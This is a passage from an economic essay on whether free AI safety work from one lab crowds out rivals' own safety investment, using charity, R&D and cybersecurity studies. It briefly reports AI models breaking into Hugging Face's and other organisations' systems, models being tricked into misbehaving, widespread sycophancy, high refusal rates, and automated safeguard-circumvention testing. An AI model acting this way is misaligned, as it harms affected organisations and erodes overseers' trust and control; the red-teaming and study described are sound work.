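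These experiments took the tax from the players' own tokens, whereas a donor lab's gift costs its rivals nothing. Eckel, Grossman and Johnston (2005), in *An experimental test of the crowding out hypothesis*, found that people can react very differently to the two. Each participant chose a charity, started with either $18 for themselves and $2 for the charity or $15 and $5, and could then give more. When the experimenters only stated the starting amounts, the extra $3 for the charity displaced almost none of the participants' own giving. When they said they had taxed the participant to fund the charity, crowding out was nearly 100 percent, although the payoffs were identical.

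A rival that downloads a free test suite is more like the untaxed participants. However, companies may be less sensitive to wording than individuals, because a manager setting a testing budget can see that the suite does the job no matter who paid for it.

Expecting help after a failure can also reduce people's own contributions, a problem known as the Samaritan's dilemma. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Crowding Out in Public Goods with a Provision Point Technology*, Hall told participants that compulsory taxes would pay for a project if they failed to fund it themselves. They contributed less than people without this backup, and Hall found that the reduction comes on top of the usual kinds of crowding out.

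### Grants to real charities

Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, used tax returns to follow 8,062 American charities from 1985 to 2002. On average, the charities received $787,000 a year in donations and $905,000 in government grants, and spent $91,000 on fundraising.

Simply comparing government grants with private donations would be misleading. After a hurricane, for example, both the government and private donors give more to relief charities, which makes grants seem to attract donations. Andreoni and Payne therefore looked for changes in grants that were unrelated to a charity's popularity, using the seniority of each state's members of Congress, which affects how much federal money reaches the state. With this method, they found that donations fell by 76 cents for each dollar of grants, whereas the simple comparison showed a rise of 2.5 cents.

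Donors themselves hardly reacted to the grants. A charity that received an extra $1,000 cut its fundraising by $141, and each dollar of fundraising had been bringing in more than $5. That cut accounts for about $800 in lost donations, slightly more than the total fall of $757. The charity saved the $141, so it had $384 more to spend on its work, and the offset rate for spending was 0.62.

The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 18 to 134 percent. The central figure also varies between 55 and 126 percent depending on which types of charity the sample includes. The fundraising finding is more consistent, since reduced fundraising accounts for at least 68 percent of the effect in every version.

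The head of an AI company's safety team, who has to ask executives for staff and computing power, is the closest equivalent to a charity's fundraiser. A competitor's free tool might weaken that request even if the executives have never heard of the tool. The team would then grow more slowly, although nobody had decided to rely on a competitor.

*Crowding Out Charitable Contributions in Canada*, by Andreoni and Payne, uses more detailed records to show who gives less when a charity receives a grant. Across more than 6,000 charities studied for up to 15 years, grants left donations from individuals largely unchanged. Part of the fall in donations came from other charities, which are professional funders with reason to find out who else is paying. Governments also seem to give less when others give more. *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, by De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking, cites studies of American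 higher education in which private gifts led governments to cut their own subsidies. An AI company setting a safety budget is more like these funders than like a small individual donor.

### Why laboratory and field results diverge

In *Government support and charitable donations*, De Wit and Bekkers (2017) combined the results of earlier studies. In experiments, an extra dollar of government support lowered private donations by 64 cents on average. In studies of real donations, it was associated with an increase of 6 cents. *The Philanthropic Consequence of Government Grants to Nonprofit Organizations*, a separate analysis of 60 studies, also found almost no correlation between grants and donations.

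Part of the gap comes from the hurricane problem, which many of the studies in the average did not correct for. An early study by Abigail Payne that did correct for it estimated crowding out of about 50 percent, according to NBER's *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*

But some careful field studies have found little crowding out. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* describes one that followed 5,000 British charities that applied for lottery grants between 2002 and 2005. The winners and losers had been on similar paths before the decision, so the losers show roughly what would have happened to the winners without a grant. The grants didn't displace other income, and medium-sized charities attracted slightly more of it.

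A likely reason that crowding out is stronger in experiments is that players know exactly how much the "government" has contributed, while most donors know very little about the grants a charity receives. Donors seem to react more where governments advertise their support. IZA World of Labor reports that donations to education fell by 8 percent in American states that spent lottery revenue on schools, and that advertising of this spending explains part of the fall. De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking add that experiments usually involve only a few contributors, which also makes crowding out stronger.

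A grant can also show donors that a charity is trustworthy. The effect is larger for young charities, which donors know less about. Safety work that a lab releases for free might similarly persuade a rival that a danger is real, if the rival has not yet formed its own view.

Even a correct figure for donations may not show whether people volunteer less or redirect their giving when government spending rises. One study of 24 countries found that higher social spending made people less likely to volunteer. Another, covering 19 countries, found that donors responded to higher welfare spending by giving more to other causes.

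### Public money and private research

Companies do research to make money, so their response to public funding may be a better guide to how AI developers behave than donors' response is. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) examines whether companies spend less of their own money on research when the government pays for more. It uses data on 26 industries across the OECD group of developed countries over 23 years, and on French firms from 1980 to 2015.

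Moretti and colleagues found that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research led companies to raise their own research spending by 5 to 6 percent. Governments may choose to support industries that are already growing, so the researchers estimated the effect using changes in military research budgets. These budgets rise and fall with wars, elections and terrorist attacks, and the changes affect aerospace much more than textiles.

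In the American aerospace industry, the estimate implies that $3.0 billion of defense research in 2002 led to $1.9 billion of extra private research. If a dollar of defense research were as valuable as a dollar of private research, the offset rate would be about −0.6. The extra private research also raised productivity, which suggests that the money paid for more than higher salaries.

Moretti and colleagues suggest several reasons for the increase. Public money can pay for laboratories and training that also serve civilian projects, the research it funds can help other firms in the industry, and some firms can't borrow enough to fund research themselves. A donated testing platform might cover similar fixed costs for a rival AI lab. But the leading AI companies can raise billions of dollars, so a shortage of money is unlikely to limit their safety research.

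The opposite result is possible if researchers are scarce, because publicly funded projects may hire people away from private ones. Similarly, if a donor AI lab hired 20 of the few researchers who can build a certain kind of safety test, its rivals might do less of that work because they couldn't find staff, even if they never used the donated test.

Most of this evidence concerns money that went to the industry or firm whose spending rose, often through a contract, whereas a donor lab gives finished work to its competitors. The international results are a closer match. For example, when American defense spending raised publicly funded research in the chemical industry, German chemical companies, which had received none of the money but could learn from the results, also increased their research.

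### Research by competing firms

A firm can learn from another firm's research or lose customers because of it. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated these effects for American companies. They used patents to measure how similar two firms' technologies were, and sales across industries to measure how directly the firms competed. To estimate cause and effect, they used changes in federal and state tax breaks for research.

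The benefit from learning was much larger than the harm from lost customers. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research is worth at least twice as much to society as to the firm that pays for it. In *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen extended the data to 2015 and found spillovers of about the same size. Smaller firms more often worked in technological niches, so their research benefited others less. A safety method designed for one lab's unusual system would likewise be less useful to other labs.

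Bloom and colleagues also examined whether firms change their own research spending when competitors do more research. Their estimates suggest that firms spend somewhat more, but this result is less certain than their finding on the value of spillovers.

Even a well-established finding about industrial research might not apply to safety research. A company that sees a competitor developing a better product has to do more research or lose sales. A competitor's safety research creates the same pressure only if customers choose products partly for safety and can tell which product is safer. Economists have disagreed on a similar question about computer security.

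### Sharing information about attacks

In the late 1990s, the US government began encouraging companies in the same industry to share information about computer attacks and how to stop them. Two theoretical papers reached opposite conclusions about how this would affect the companies' own security spending.

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) modelled firms that can use part of what others learn, and found that each firm spends less on security once they share information. Suppose two firms have the same costs and losses as the low-cost lab, which bought 2.30 units of safety for 23 when acting alone. If each can also use half of the other's work, it needs to buy only 1.54 units, for about 15. Each firm saves money but is no safer, because its expected losses stay at 10. Gordon and colleagues also show that, under other assumptions about how security reduces losses, sharing can raise or lower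 the level of security. They warn that each firm will be tempted to receive information without providing any.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) added customers, who buy more from firms with better security. In their model, sharing information and investing in security are complements. Suppose a firm has 1,000 customers, earns 10 from each, and could do security work that would win it 1 percent more customers, which is worth 100. If shared information makes customers more confident in the industry, the firm might have 1,200 customers and earn 11 from each. The same work would then be worth 132, so the firm would have more reason to do it. Gal-Or and Ghose found that sharing is most valuable in highly competitive industries and to large firms.

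The disagreement arises from different assumptions about whether customers notice security and pay for it. In Gordon and colleagues' model, security only prevents losses, so a firm stops investing once it has prevented enough of them. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, security also attracts buyers. Both papers contain only theory about what firms should do, with no measurements of what they did.

AI safety work includes both kinds. Business customers may ask whether a model leaks confidential data, so a company can profit from preventing leaks better than its rivals do. Customers are much less likely to ask whether the model would help someone design a pathogen. Free work on leaks is therefore more likely to encourage investment than free work on pathogen risks, at least among companies that care only about profit.

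### OpenSSL and the Heartbleed flaw

OpenSSL is free software that encrypts the traffic between websites and their visitors. By 2014 much of the internet relied on it, as did many of the world's richest technology companies. The foundation that supported it typically received about $2,000 a year in donations, and only one developer worked on OpenSSL full time. The foundation earned more from consulting, but clients mostly paid for features they wanted.

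In April 2014, a Google engineer and the Finnish security company Codenomicon made public Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that they had found separately. One feature let a computer check that a connection was still open by sending a short message for the server to repeat, but the software didn't check whether the message's stated length was correct. An attacker could send one word, state its length as 64 kilobytes, and receive that word followed by whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. The flaw had been in released versions for two years. The internet research company Netcraft estimated that about half a million trusted websites were vulnerable.

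Within weeks, more than a dozen companies, including Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, had joined a fund for neglected software of this kind. Each promised $100,000 a year for three years, and the fund soon paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers. Google also started its own version of OpenSSL, as did the volunteers behind the operating system OpenBSD.

Companies that compete fiercely can depend for years on a shared safety good without paying for its upkeep, but this does not establish that the free good crowded out their own investment. Without OpenSSL, each company might have written or bought its own encryption software, and some of those programs would probably have been worse, because encryption is easy to get wrong. OpenSSL may therefore have displaced a great deal of spending and still made the internet safer.

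The widely used program did displace checking. Each company could assume that somebody else had examined it, and very few had. AI labs could make the same assumption about a donated safety test. If five labs use the test and none of them pays anyone to look for dangers it misses, all five will miss those dangers.

At least two theories could explain the donations after Heartbleed. In the standard model, contributors give more when others give less, so companies that had overestimated the total effort on OpenSSL would give more once they learned the truth. But the companies made equal pledges, in public and at about the same time, which looks more like an agreement to contribute if others do.

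### People who match what others give

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) tested how common this kind of matching is. They put 44 people into groups of four and gave each person 20 tokens. A token paid 1 to a player who kept it, or 0.4 to every group member if it went into a shared project, so each contributed token benefited the group but left the contributor 0.6 worse off. Each participant then stated how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three.

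About half the participants contributed more when others contributed more, which economists call *conditional cooperation*. Nearly a third contributed nothing whatever the others did. Another 14 percent increased their contributions until the others were giving about half their tokens, then reduced them. Most conditional cooperators gave slightly less than the average of the others, so Fischbacher and colleagues expected contributions to decline if the game was repeated, even in groups without a complete free rider.

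Conditional cooperation lets generous people influence others by going first. Güth, Levati, Sutter and van der Heijden (2007) had one member of each group contribute before the rest, and these groups contributed more than groups without a leader. They contributed even more when the leader could exclude members from the group. A lab loses that power once it has published its work for everyone.

Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007) found that when only the first player knew how valuable the shared project was, the second player treated a contribution as evidence that the project was worth supporting, and total contributions rose. When both players already knew the value, contributing in turn made little difference. A lab with the most capable models may be the first to see a new danger. Rivals could learn more from its spending on a free test for that danger than from a public warning, because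 a warning costs almost nothing.

These results do not necessarily contradict the crowding out in Andreoni's experiment, because the games gave players different incentives. In the matching experiments, a token always returned 0.4 to the contributor, no matter how much others gave. A selfish player would give nothing from the start and so could not cut back when others gave more. In Andreoni's game, a student's contribution became less useful to that student as others gave more. Matching experiments therefore measure how strongly people reciprocate when they have no practical reason to cut back. A rival AI lab does have such a reason when a finished test suite is already available to it.

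An experiment by Brookshire and colleagues, which Andreoni describes, is closer to the position of a donor lab. They gave one player a larger share of the benefits from the shared good. That player contributed more, which appeared to encourage the others to contribute. Andreoni concluded that gifts from other players might increase contributions, even though government funding reduces them.

### How closely these cases resemble rival AI labs

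There are few leading AI developers, and they compete directly, watch one another's releases closely and have a lot at stake. The table orders the cases by how well they match this description.

| Case | Few players | Direct competition | Visible effort | Large stakes | Response to others' effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research by competing firms | In some industries | Yes | Partly | Yes | Somewhat more research, on weak evidence |
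| OpenSSL | A few large users among many | Among some users | Public code, obscure funding | Yes | Almost no funding before the flaw, joint funding after |
| Defense research | In some industries | Often | Partly | Yes | More private research, with an offset rate near −0.6 in aerospace |
| Laboratory games | Yes | No | Yes | No | Offset rate of 0.64 on average in tests of government support |
| Gifts to charities | No | No | Rarely | Rarely | From no offset to about 0.76 |

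The best measurements of crowding out come from the cases least like AI. Studies of companies are more relevant, but they mostly concern research that helps a company sell something, which is a weaker guide to work on catastrophic risks. In a ranking by similarity to AI, Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety programme, would be near the top because its members are large, well-known competitors, while the road-safety studies, which cover millions of drivers, would be near the bottom.

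The average of almost no crowding out in real charity is the riskiest figure to apply to AI, because it depends partly on donors not knowing what others have given. AI safety researchers often read a competitor's paper the day it appears, and a manager deciding whether to build a test can easily find out that a free one exists. This makes AI companies more like the students in the laboratory experiments, who knew exactly what the others had provided. The laboratory figure may still overstate how much a gift crowds out, because in most of those experiments the players had paid for the public contribution themselves.

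## What can be observed among AI developers

No published study appears to estimate how much one AI lab's free safety work changes another lab's safety work. The closest substitute is a simulation in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In its audit example, every lab's safety share rises from 5 to 25 percent, but the labs cancel part of the benefit by raising their capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing power, the highest share the model allows. This result follows from assumptions about what labs want rather than from measurements of actual companies. The evidence about actual companies is indirect, and most of it comes from the companies themselves.

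### How much safety work there is to cut

The 5 percent in that simulation is also an assumption, which Gan uses as a reference share and doesn't attribute to any lab. Companies' statements about compute can also be misleading. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. It dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that much.

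In August 2026, after OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI announced closer monitoring of its models. The Next Web reported this in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The 20 percent is for monitoring models at work, so we can't compare it with Gan's 5 percent for safety research.

Even an accurate figure for a lab's spending on monitoring would be a poor measure of crowding out. Suppose a lab has 120 units of compute and uses 100 for training and 20 for monitoring. If a donor's software halves the monitoring compute needed per unit of training, the lab can use 109 units for training and 11 for monitoring. Its spending on monitoring then falls by nearly half, although it watches its models as closely as before. The 9 percent increase in training is the change that matters for risk.

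For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke used an AI model to sort the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers into safety, capabilities and other topics. The share of publications about safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and clearly fell at Anthropic, the lab with the strongest reputation for safety.

Readers of the analysis objected that it had missed posts on Anthropic's separate alignment site, and that DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to language models. They also noted that labs rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. The safety share of a lab's posts can also fall without any cut in safety work. If a lab publishes ten safety posts and ten others one year, then ten and thirty the next, the share falls from 50 to 25 percent. *On closed-door AI safety research* adds that labs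 may withhold safety findings that would help rivals' capabilities, or delay them until the public cares more about safety.

Developers differ widely in how much they test before release. The July 2025 AI Safety Index found that only three of seven developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. If the other four (xAI, Meta, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek) reported all their testing, a free test for such capabilities could have displaced little existing work at those four companies, though it could still have delayed work they would have started later.

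A developer outside the leading group can also test seriously. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how the company tested Inkling, a model that anyone can download and modify. The company ran its own tests for help with weapons, cyberattacks and other misuse, gave four outside organisations early access, and trained the model further to see how dangerous someone else could make it.

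Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company built an automated system to find ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. The goal was to match or exceed what hundreds of outsiders had found for cash rewards, and Anthropic declared the goal met in October 2026. If Anthropic gave the system away, a rival could cancel its own rewards programme and still find more flaws than before.

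### Borrowed tools

If a donated tool replaces a rival's own work, the documents for one of the rival's models might describe an in-house test, and those for the next model only the donated one. If the tool prompts new work, the rival's first test on a topic might be borrowed, with an in-house test following later. xAI moved from Anthropic's sycophancy test to its own benchmark, which looks more like the second pattern than the first. But xAI might have written its own benchmark anyway, and outsiders can't easily check an in-house test.

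Nvidia built a safety classifier from Llama Guard, a model Meta released in December 2023 that labels prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. Nvidia researchers collected a new set of conversations, had people label them, and used them to train Llama Guard further. They released the result in 2024 under the name Aegis. Using Llama Guard saved Nvidia the work of building one classifier from scratch, and Nvidia did its own work to improve it. But the same project also trained a classifier from one of Nvidia's own models, so the company would probably have had one without Meta's help.

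Developers have also copied Anthropic's idea of a public safety framework. Finke notes that critics call OpenAI's framework derivative of Anthropic's. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 13 organisations had published one by October 2025. A company can't download a framework that fits its own models and staff, so each copy took some work. However, many of these companies had also promised governments that they would publish one, so Anthropic's example alone might not have been enough.

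Rivals' use of Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, is harder to trace, because a lab can run the software on unreleased models without telling anyone.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is confident that the company's example leads rivals to improve their safety practices. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies adopt published safety methods and match responsible practices. Amodei gives recruitment as a mechanism. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always "become much more interested" in the practice.

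This testimony comes from an interested party, gives no figures, and describes interest in a practice rather than spending on it. The mechanism also depends on Anthropic having something its rivals lack. A rival benefits from adopting a practice that job applicants can see, such as letting outsiders inspect its models. A free testing tool that every company can install gives applicants no reason to prefer one company over another, so competition for recruits would do little to make rivals add to it.

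### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results that August. Both companies switched off some of their usual safeguards for the tests. OpenAI found that Claude models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but could sometimes be tricked into misbehaving. On questions designed to provoke false answers, Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with misuse, and that sycophancy was a problem in nearly every model from both companies.

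Each company received free safety work from a direct competitor. Unlike downloading a tool, taking part in the exchange required each company to have tests and people who could run them. A company without them would have had nothing to offer, so this kind of exchange rewards in-house work, as does a method that only experienced researchers can use.

The companies' next steps fit several explanations. OpenAI said GPT-5, which it had released shortly before the results came out, improved on sycophancy, false answers and misuse. It must have done most of that work before it saw Anthropic's full findings. In October, Anthropic released Petri, having used similar auditing software in the exchange. The exchange may have encouraged Anthropic to share more of its work for free, though it had also developed the software to test its own models. Neither step shows whether the companies spent more or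 less time on their own testing because of what they had received.

The exchange didn't end their rivalry. At the start of August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but said it would keep access open for safety evaluations. The tests covered only models that were already public. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suggests that the companies may have feared regulators' attention, because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Help that arrives after a release can improve only later models, and a lab still needs its own tests to decide whether to release the current one, so the exchange probably displaced little of the labs' own safety investment.

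### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies have written down how their precautions may change when rivals change theirs. Williams and colleagues found that under at least six of the 13 frameworks, companies judge risk partly by comparison with competitors' models. The six belong to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the overall risk of severe harm won't rise meaningfully. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

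Under this clause, the two companies' safeguards are complements, because a rival's carelessness permits OpenAI to take less care. A donor that gave the careless rival good safeguards would remove OpenAI's reason to relax. Crowding out would involve OpenAI doing less because others are doing more, which the clause doesn't allow. The clause may not last, however. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company began revising the framework in August 2026. The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework still in preparation.

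Anthropic's promises now depend more on its rivals than they did at first. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It gave up that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The change was less abrupt than it seemed, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay by someone at Anthropic. Earlier versions of the policy had already warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones.

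Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one careful developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It therefore separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from promises that depend on them. Two of these promises concern models that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically accelerate AI progress:

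- If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections, and delay until it can.

The remaining promise has no such threshold. If a competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort to meet or exceed that performance standard", though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. Publishing a method makes it cheaper to copy, so a rival's free research could trigger this promise. But the promise covers the level of protection, not spending, so Anthropic could keep it by adopting the rival's method and closing the team that had built its own.

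Whether all competitors have strong protections depends heavily on the least careful one. Suppose four competitors each have a 90 percent chance of making a strong safety argument and a fifth has a 20 percent chance, all independent. The chance that all five succeed is 13 percent. Free safety work that raised the fifth competitor's chance to 80 percent would raise that chance to 52 percent, while work that made the other four certain to succeed would raise it only to 20 percent.

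The other frameworks include less on this. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 version that it might not follow its own safety measures unless other developers took similar ones. It removed the warning in September 2025, but Williams and colleagues note that it may still adjust its security when a model is no more capable than public models with weaker protection. Meta's February 2025 framework counts a model as critically dangerous only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a Meta model might no longer meet that definition if a rival had already released an equally dangerous one without safeguards. xAI has a framework but isn't among the six. Williams and colleagues write "at least six", so its absence is only weak evidence that xAI ignores what rivals do.

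Thinking Machines Lab made a similar comparison for an actual release, Inkling. It mainly asked whether the model would add material risk beyond that of existing open models, and concluded that this was unlikely. Inkling would have faced a stricter test if a donor's free safeguards had made the existing models much safer and had been hard to remove.

Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can safely relax its safeguards just because a competitor has. The company may misjudge the rival's model or overlook safeguards the rival still has. Some harms also grow with the number of users. If a careless lab serves 10 percent of users and a lab serving 50 percent copies it, the share of users exposed to the risk rises from 10 to 60 percent. Small concessions can also add up. If six companies in turn each accept 3 percent more risk than the one before, the last accepts 19 percent more than the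 original level.

These clauses are the best available evidence that leading developers' required safeguards change together. They provide little evidence about discretionary work, such as research into how models reason, which a company could still cut when a rival publishes more of it.

### Why changes in safety work are hard to interpret

A company's safety work can increase after it receives free help and still be lower than it would have been without that help. Suppose a rival would have added 30 safety staff after a serious incident, but adds only 20 because a donated tool does some of the work. An outsider sees an increase of 20 and might call it crowding in, although the tool reduced hiring by ten.

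Incidents of this kind occurred across the industry in 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed cases in which their models had reached real organisations' systems during tests. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that the Hugging Face breach gave companies much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety. Any tool released that year would have coincided with more safety work at several companies, whatever effect the tool had.

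The essay also argues that safety work can displace later investment by preventing the incidents that would have prompted it. Suppose a lab that lags on safety has a 40 percent chance of a public scandal this year, after which it would hire 20 safety engineers. A free tool that halves the chance of a scandal also halves the expected hiring, from eight engineers to four. Comparing the lab's budgets before and after the tool's release might not reveal this effect, because the scandal never happened. The essay offers no data for the argument, which applies only to work that prevents visible failures. It exempts ambitious alignment research, for example, which may not affect everyday incidents. Preventing a scandal also spares the people it would have hurt, so lower hiring doesn't by itself make the tool a mistake.

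Regulation can also increase safety work. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to show how its practices fitted California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice. If a company adds a test because a law requires it, the test may appear soon after a donor's release but have no connection to that release.

Safety work that also improves the product is hard to interpret too. In Tsoy's model, a supplier invests in safety partly because it can charge customers more for a safer language model. A company that does more of this work in response to another lab's free safety work may therefore only be trying to increase sales. Dafoe, who has also worked on models of AI races, suggests counting as safety only the neglected work that remains after a company has done everything that helps it compete. By that definition, work to stop a model from leaking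 customers' data might hardly count, while work on pathogen risks would count in full. Crowding out matters most for this neglected work, which companies have the least commercial reason to report.

The order of events can suggest influence without proving it. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators with access similar to employees'. The White House accord encouraged similar steps in September. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models and safeguards from the inside. OpenAI may have been matching Anthropic, keeping a promise to the government, or repairing its reputation after its own incidents.

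Decisions to pause are no easier to interpret. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI paused some work in August, Anthropic didn't follow, because it considered its existing safeguards sufficient. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30. Researchers who ended their study in October would have found no response, and those who ended it in December would have to determine whether Anthropic was responding to OpenAI or to the growing capabilities of its own models.

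### A test that could separate the explanations

A better study would compare developers that can easily use a donated tool with developers that can't. Both groups face the same incidents, news and laws, so a difference in safety investment that appears after the release is more likely to come from the tool. Petri is a possible case, since it has a clear release date and suits companies whose products are conversational models better than companies that mainly build robots or video generators.

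Outside engineers would first rate how well the tool fits each developer's systems, without seeing how much testing the developer does. Researchers would then count each developer's in-house tests in the year before the tool's release and the year after. The results might look like this, with invented numbers.

| Developers | In-house tests before | In-house tests after | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
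| Tool fits well | 12 | 9 | −3 |
| Tool fits badly | 10 | 12 | +2 |

The tool has displaced five of the first group's tests, counting the three it cut and the two it would probably have added without the tool, as the second group did. If the tool does the work of eight in-house tests, and every test is equally useful and finds different faults, the offset rate is 5/8, or 0.63. If the first group had instead gone from 12 tests to 16, the tool would have crowded in two.

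This reasoning works only if testing in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the release. Developers whose systems suit a donor's tool are likely to resemble the donor, and they may already have been expanding or shrinking their safety teams faster than others. Researchers could check whether testing in the two groups changed by similar amounts in the few years before the release, though many developers are too new to have such a record. Staff hours would be a better measure than the number of tests, because counting tests gives one that took a week the same weight as one that took a year.

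Comparing two kinds of testing inside the same company removes some of these problems. A new law or a change of chief executive could affect both kinds, but a tool for detecting deception shouldn't directly replace tests for biological risks. Suppose a company does 100 hours a week of each, and after the tool's release does 60 on deception and 120 on biology. If an incident would have raised both to 120 without the tool, the tool has displaced 60 hours of testing. But if the company moved 20 of the freed hours to biology and nothing else changed, total testing has fallen by only 20 hours. These figures fit both explanations, so researchers would also have to ask where the deception testers went.

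With access to company records, the assessors now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic could collect staff hours by type of test without publishing anything that would help a competitor. To detect risk compensation, they could also record how long each company waits between finishing its tests and releasing a model, and whether a free tool shortens the wait.

A donor could produce stronger evidence by choosing at random which rivals get the tool first. If three of six developers received it three months early, there would be only 20 ways to choose them, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance one time in 20. Using two tools, each with its own draw, would reduce that to one in 400. But the other three developers would go without the tool for three months. They might also postpone their own testing once they heard it was coming, which would make the tool appear to displace less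 work than it did.

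## When the response defeats the purpose of giving, and how a gift can be shaped to prevent it

A donor lab has to decide whether to give before anyone has measured how its rivals will respond. The argument against giving is that rivals do less safety work when a donor does more, which cancels the gift's benefit, so the donor should stop giving and let them face the results of their own neglect.

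The first step holds only for rivals that have safety work to drop or would soon have started some. The second requires an offset rate of at least 1, and most rates economists have measured in charitable giving and laboratory experiments are lower. A gift with a direct benefit of B and an offset rate of r has a net benefit of (1 − r)B. A gift worth 10 with an offset rate of 0.6 therefore leaves 4, so the world is still safer than it would have been without the gift, even though rivals have cancelled more than half of its benefit.

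Whether the donor should stop depends on what else it could do with the money. The gift that leaves 4 is better than an alternative worth 3 but worse than one worth 5. In general, giving beats an alternative worth A if r is below 1 − A/B, which is 0.7 when A is 3 and 0.5 when A is 5. A donor with good alternatives should therefore stop well before the offset is complete.

Rivals may also respond if the donor works on its own AI models instead of giving. If that work would be worth 8 with no response, it is worth only 4 when the response cancels half its value. In some of the race models, however, a lab that slows down leads its rivals to slow down too, so slowing down is worth more than its direct effect.

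The comparison also changes once a lab has completed a study for its own use, because keeping the results secret won't get the money back. If publishing costs the equivalent of 0.5 units of safety and leaves a benefit of 4, the lab should publish, even if it would have done better to fund something else in the first place.

An offset rate above 1 would be a reason not to give even if giving were free. *AI safety a climb to armageddon* presents a philosophical argument that safety efforts can do net harm in this way. It assumes that AI will inevitably fail, that a more powerful system does more damage when it fails, and that safety measures let systems become more powerful before they fail. If safety work delays a certain failure until it does 6 units of harm instead of 3, the work doubles the harm. But if the same work also cuts the chance of failure from 100 to 40 percent, the expected harm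 falls to 2.4. The argument therefore relies heavily on failure being inevitable, an assumption few donors would accept.

### Years of reliable help

Even if one gift does good, a steady supply might teach rivals to neglect safety, a problem known as the Samaritan's dilemma. According to a ProMarket article, the Samaritan in James Buchanan's account helps only to get the recipient to work, and gains nothing from the recipient simply being better off. Refusing help would restore the recipient's effort, but the Samaritan would first have to watch the recipient suffer.

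A donor lab that wants fewer accidents benefits from every accident its gift prevents, whether or not the rival makes its own effort on safety. It still has reason to worry about what the rival will be able to do later.

In a hypothetical example, a rival does safety work worth 6 units a year, and a donor starts giving it another 10 units a year. The rival reduces its own work to 4 units in the first year, 2 in the second and none from the third. The net gain is 8 units in the first year and 6 in the second. It then stays at 4 units a year because the rival has nothing left to cut. Over five years, the total gain is 26 units.

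If the donor then stops and its tools become obsolete, the rival has no safety staff. If the rival takes three years to rebuild its team and falls short by 6, 4 and 2 units in those years, it loses 12 units, and the net gain is still 14. If it never rebuilds, losing 6 units a year wipes out the earlier gain of 26 during the fifth year. The rival could also use the years of help to build riskier models, and this example sets no limit on that added risk.

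The donor can reduce the danger by making sure its tools will be maintained even if it loses interest in them, as Anthropic may have done by handing Petri to a nonprofit. It could also announce well in advance when support will end, which would give rivals time to hire staff.

### When only careful labs use the gift

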